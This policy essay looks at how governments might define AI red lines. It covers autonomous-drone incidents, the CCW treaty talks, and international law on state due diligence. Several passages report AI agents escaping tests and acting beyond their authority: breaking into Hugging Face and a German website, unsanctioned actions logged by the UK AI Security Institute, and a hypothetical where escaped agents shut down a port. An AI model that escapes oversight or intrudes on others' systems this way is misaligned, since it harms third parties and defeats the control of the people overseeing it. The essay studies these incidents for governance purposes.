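Specialists also struggle to define red lines precisely. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) discuss "meaningful uplift", a common phrase for AI that gives real help to someone making a biological weapon. They think the phrase identifies the right concern but is not quantified well enough to be enforced consistently. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, by an international group of scientists, also relies on words like "unduly" and "substantially". But it makes developers responsible for showing that their systems will not cross a line, so a doubtful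 case would count against the developer, provided someone had the authority to judge the evidence.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for longer, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Working drafts by its expert group describe weapons that can select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. The drafts also call for human judgement and control appropriate to the context, but they do not settle how specifically a person must choose the target. Some anti-ship missiles already search for a target after launch, and navies that own them are unlikely to accept a definition that would ban them.

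### Libya, Bakhmut and Zaporizhzhia

In March 2021 a UN panel of experts on Libya reported that forces allied with the Tripoli government had used drones against retreating fighters in 2020. The panel described the Turkish-made Kargu-2 as an autonomous weapon, programmed to attack without a data link to its operator. It did not establish that a drone had killed anyone in this mode, and the manufacturer said that an operator had to approve an attack. The case raises the question of whether a weapon is autonomous because it can select targets or only when it does so. We cannot use the case to settle that question, because nobody has shown how the operators used the drones.

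The reported killings near Bakhmut in 2024 are a more useful case. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes ten drones that flew into a field and killed at least two soldiers. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that AI had identified the targets, and that "we know everything will be dead" in the chosen area. Software selected the soldiers within a field that people had chosen. If governments agreed that no human had selected the targets in this attack, "select" would mean choosing each individual target. Otherwise, a commander could claim to have selected every target in an area by marking the area on a map.

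The evidence comes largely from a manufacturer, which has a commercial reason to make the drones sound effective. The dead were enemy soldiers, whom Ukraine could lawfully have attacked with ordinary weapons, so a complaint could only be about the method. Russia would be the obvious state to complain, but it opposes negotiating rules on such weapons.

In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. According to Castellanos-Jankiewicz, it had been programmed to destroy propane tanks at a gas station, and forensic analysis showed that it was flying with no link to its operators. It failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians.

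This is the worst of the three incidents in humanitarian terms, but it would be a poor paradigm case for defining "select". The drone apparently never chose the people it killed. It hit a building, which a drone following a fixed route could also do. The strike is more useful for defining "human control", because nobody could have called the drone off. If states treated it as an example of lost control, control would have to last until impact. If they decided that the operators had exercised control by choosing the tanks before launch, the requirement would exclude very little.

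Castellanos-Jankiewicz worries that the expert group's latest text allows something close to the second reading. The text covers human control before and during deployment, but after jamming cuts the link, only the instructions given before launch matter. Jamming can also prevent anyone from verifying afterwards what a drone saw or targeted. Russia could therefore blame a malfunction, and other governments might struggle to disprove it.

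The incident could also narrow the rule. If people come to picture an uncontrolled weapon as a drone with no link to anyone, a drone whose operator has two seconds to approve each target will look controlled by comparison.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The Irish Times (2026) reported that in August 2026 the UN and the Red Cross urged states to begin treaty talks that November at the review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that nearly 100 countries spoke in favour of negotiating a binding ban. The Convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, and the United States was among the countries that opposed a specific mandate to negotiate.

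Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, traces how the wording changed through the last night of talks. The original proposal was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. "Protocol" first became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding provisions, with the presumption of a protocol", and then the presumption was dropped. At about two in the morning on 21 November, the draft proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia rejected "negotiate" and reportedly objected to "prohibitions and restrictions" as well. By half past three both were gone, and states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

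Løvold, who favours a treaty, considers this a setback that lets Russia or the United States veto any binding rule. The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result a significant step forward and a mandate to begin drafting. The change from "negotiate" to "elaborate" is less serious than it looks, since the UN General Assembly also used "elaborate" in 2019 when it launched the talks that led to the UN convention on cybercrime. But that mandate specified a convention, while the Geneva text specifies only an "instrument", which might not be binding. Losing the word "protocol" therefore probably mattered more than losing "negotiate".

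The three deaths in Zaporizhzhia four months earlier did not produce a stronger text. States acted much faster after the Soviet Union shot down Flight 007, but the Soviet Union had no veto at ICAO, and no government planned to shoot down airliners as a normal way of fighting. Russia and Ukraine are developing autonomous drones while at war. An incident gives other governments little leverage over a state that expects to keep using the weapon.

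### An escape with no foreign victim

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) describes the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 as an American model going out of control and hacking an American company. The best-known legal claim by a government is California's lawsuit against OpenAI, which relies on state law. A claim by one country against another would need a foreign victim. *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (Schneier on Security, 2026) points out that Hugging Face has French origins. France would still find it hard to treat an attack on an American company as an injury to itself. Countries whose citizens' data the agents reached might have a slightly better case.

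Less famous incidents fit international law better. OpenAI's agents reportedly took over a German website in May, so that incident has a foreign victim, though perhaps not enough damage for a government to complain about. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) notes that the UK AI Security Institute, which is part of the British government, recorded nineteen events in which agents took unsanctioned action during its own tests. If an agent in one of the institute's tests broke into a foreign computer, the injured state would not need to argue that Britain had supervised a company badly, because Britain itself would have been running the test.

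If the agents that attacked Hugging Face had come from a Chinese laboratory, Washington would have had an American victim, a foreign source and a strong political reason to react. A private company's accident is not normally an act of the state, so Washington could not simply have treated the attack as China's own conduct. It would have had a better case that China had failed to take reasonable care, but the United States has not accepted a general duty of that kind in cyberspace. It might well have imposed sanctions without saying which international rule had been broken, as it did after NotPetya. If it had named a rule, other governments could have cited it against the United States the next time an American model escaped.

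Governments responded to the wider danger mainly with joint statements. On 22 September 2026, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most capable models and a possible international oversight body, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). The United States relied more on companies to police themselves. A week later, Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026) reported on an agreement described as "morally binding".

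Nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) on 9 November. Neither the United States nor China signed, but OpenAI and Hugging Face did. The signatories saw value in classifying incidents the same way and sharing information about "serious cyber and AI control incidents". They did not define an AI control incident or mention the break-in. Still, "AI control incident" may be the term that the break-in is most likely to define, because the company whose agents escaped and the company they attacked both signed a text that uses it.

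An agreement that includes Washington and Beijing may require a worse incident. Hendrix (2026), in *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance*, interviewed Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, who worked on US-China cyber discussions for more than a decade. Nguyen does not expect the two governments to agree on anything "unless there is a major incident that will have to force their hands". Schwab and colleagues cite research from the think tank Chatham House with a similar conclusion, that meaningful coordination becomes feasible only after a cross-border AI crisis, and only if it can build on existing institutions.

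Chernobyl supports this view, since governments had ignored much the same notification rules until the reactor exploded. But the type of rule would depend on the type of incident. Nguyen has in mind criminals who use freely downloadable models to harm people in both countries. Such an incident might produce an agreement on releasing these models, but that agreement would offer little guidance on a developer whose own agents escape. In the same interview, Graham Webster of Stanford was more hopeful about measures that each country could take separately, without having to trust the other.

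### What would a host state owe?

Existing law might already place a duty on the countries where developers work. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* says that states "arguably" have to exercise care when they allow companies to develop and deploy AI agents on their territory. This due diligence would cover malfunction and misuse, and would protect foreign companies and individuals as well as foreign states. One advantage of this argument is that an injured state would not have to show that the host government directed the agents.

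The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on cross-border harm apply only to physical consequences, so they would not cover stolen data. Supporters of a state duty to prevent such harm would have to rely more on the Corfu Channel judgment, which concerns acts against the rights of other states, and it is doubtful that every intrusion into a private company qualifies. The United States, which hosts many of the leading developers, would also dispute the duty itself.

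Just Security also acknowledges that states usually answer for foreseeable harm, while agents may behave unpredictably. The incidents of 2026 have made unpredictability a much weaker excuse. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK institute have all published accounts of agents acting against real systems during tests, so a government that hosts developers can hardly claim that nobody expected such behaviour. An incident can therefore have a legal effect by changing what governments should have known, even if it does not define a prohibited act.

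Suppose AI agents escape from a company's test in state A and shut down the computers of a port in state B. A had never required companies to isolate such tests, and it required them to report an escape only if someone was hurt. If the duty depends on actual knowledge, A is probably not in breach until B complains. If it depends on what A should have known, the published incidents are evidence against A, and its reporting threshold looks like a way to avoid learning about escapes.

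A could reply that its laws were no weaker than most. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions that host no developer of the most advanced models and found that only the EU legally requires model developers to evaluate their models. But reasonable care depends on the risk, so a country that hosts developers of the most advanced models should have to do more than one that doesn't.

### Wait for an incident or define the terms first?

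One argument for waiting is that real events expose bad definitions. Until agents attacked Hugging Face, few people would have noticed that California's reporting law might not cover such an attack. A serious incident also gives governments a reason to make concessions. The main weakness of waiting is that the first serious incident may be irreversible. HOLO's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity* (2025) quotes Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, one of the organisers of the Global Call, as saying at its launch that the goal was "not to react after a major incident occurs". The risk of irreversible harm is a very strong argument against waiting in the case of biological weapons, but less strong for escaped agents, which have so far provided several warnings without killing anyone.

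Waiting also assumes that people will recognise the incident when it happens. Jackson and colleagues report that incident records often lack detail on what the AI system did, and that its contribution is hard to separate from that of the humans involved. After a biological attack, governments could spend years arguing about whether a model had given meaningful help.

If governments define the terms first, they have a text ready when the political mood changes, as the negotiators did after Chernobyl. But drafters without a real case may choose words that are too vague, or set a threshold that almost nothing meets. Governments also have little reason to hurry. UN Secretary-General António Guterres, speaking in Barbados on 23 November, only weeks before the Global Call's deadline, asked states to develop a multilateral framework within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral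 framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

A treaty could combine the two approaches by including worked examples next to each open term. Under "loss of control", it could state that agents that leave a test and enter another company's computers are covered even if they injure nobody, while agents that crash inside the test are not. Lawyers might then treat the examples as the limits of the rule. Governments would also resist any example that resembled their own conduct, so Russia would be unlikely to accept one based on Zaporizhzhia.

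**Joint investigation** would deal with the uncertain facts that make the weapons incidents so hard to use, but investigators can struggle to get the evidence. ICAO waited almost ten years for Flight 007's recorders. With AI, the most important evidence is likely to be in a developer's logs or a military's files. The greater openness about serious incidents and near misses that Guterres asked for would help, but investigators need a right to see the records.

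Scheduled reviews would let states update the examples. The CCW already holds a review conference every five years, and the one in November showed how easily a single state can weaken the result when every state has to agree. An AI treaty could instead count silence as acceptance, as the oil treaties do for compensation limits, so that one or two objecting governments could not block new examples. But the states whose conduct matters most might then refuse to join.
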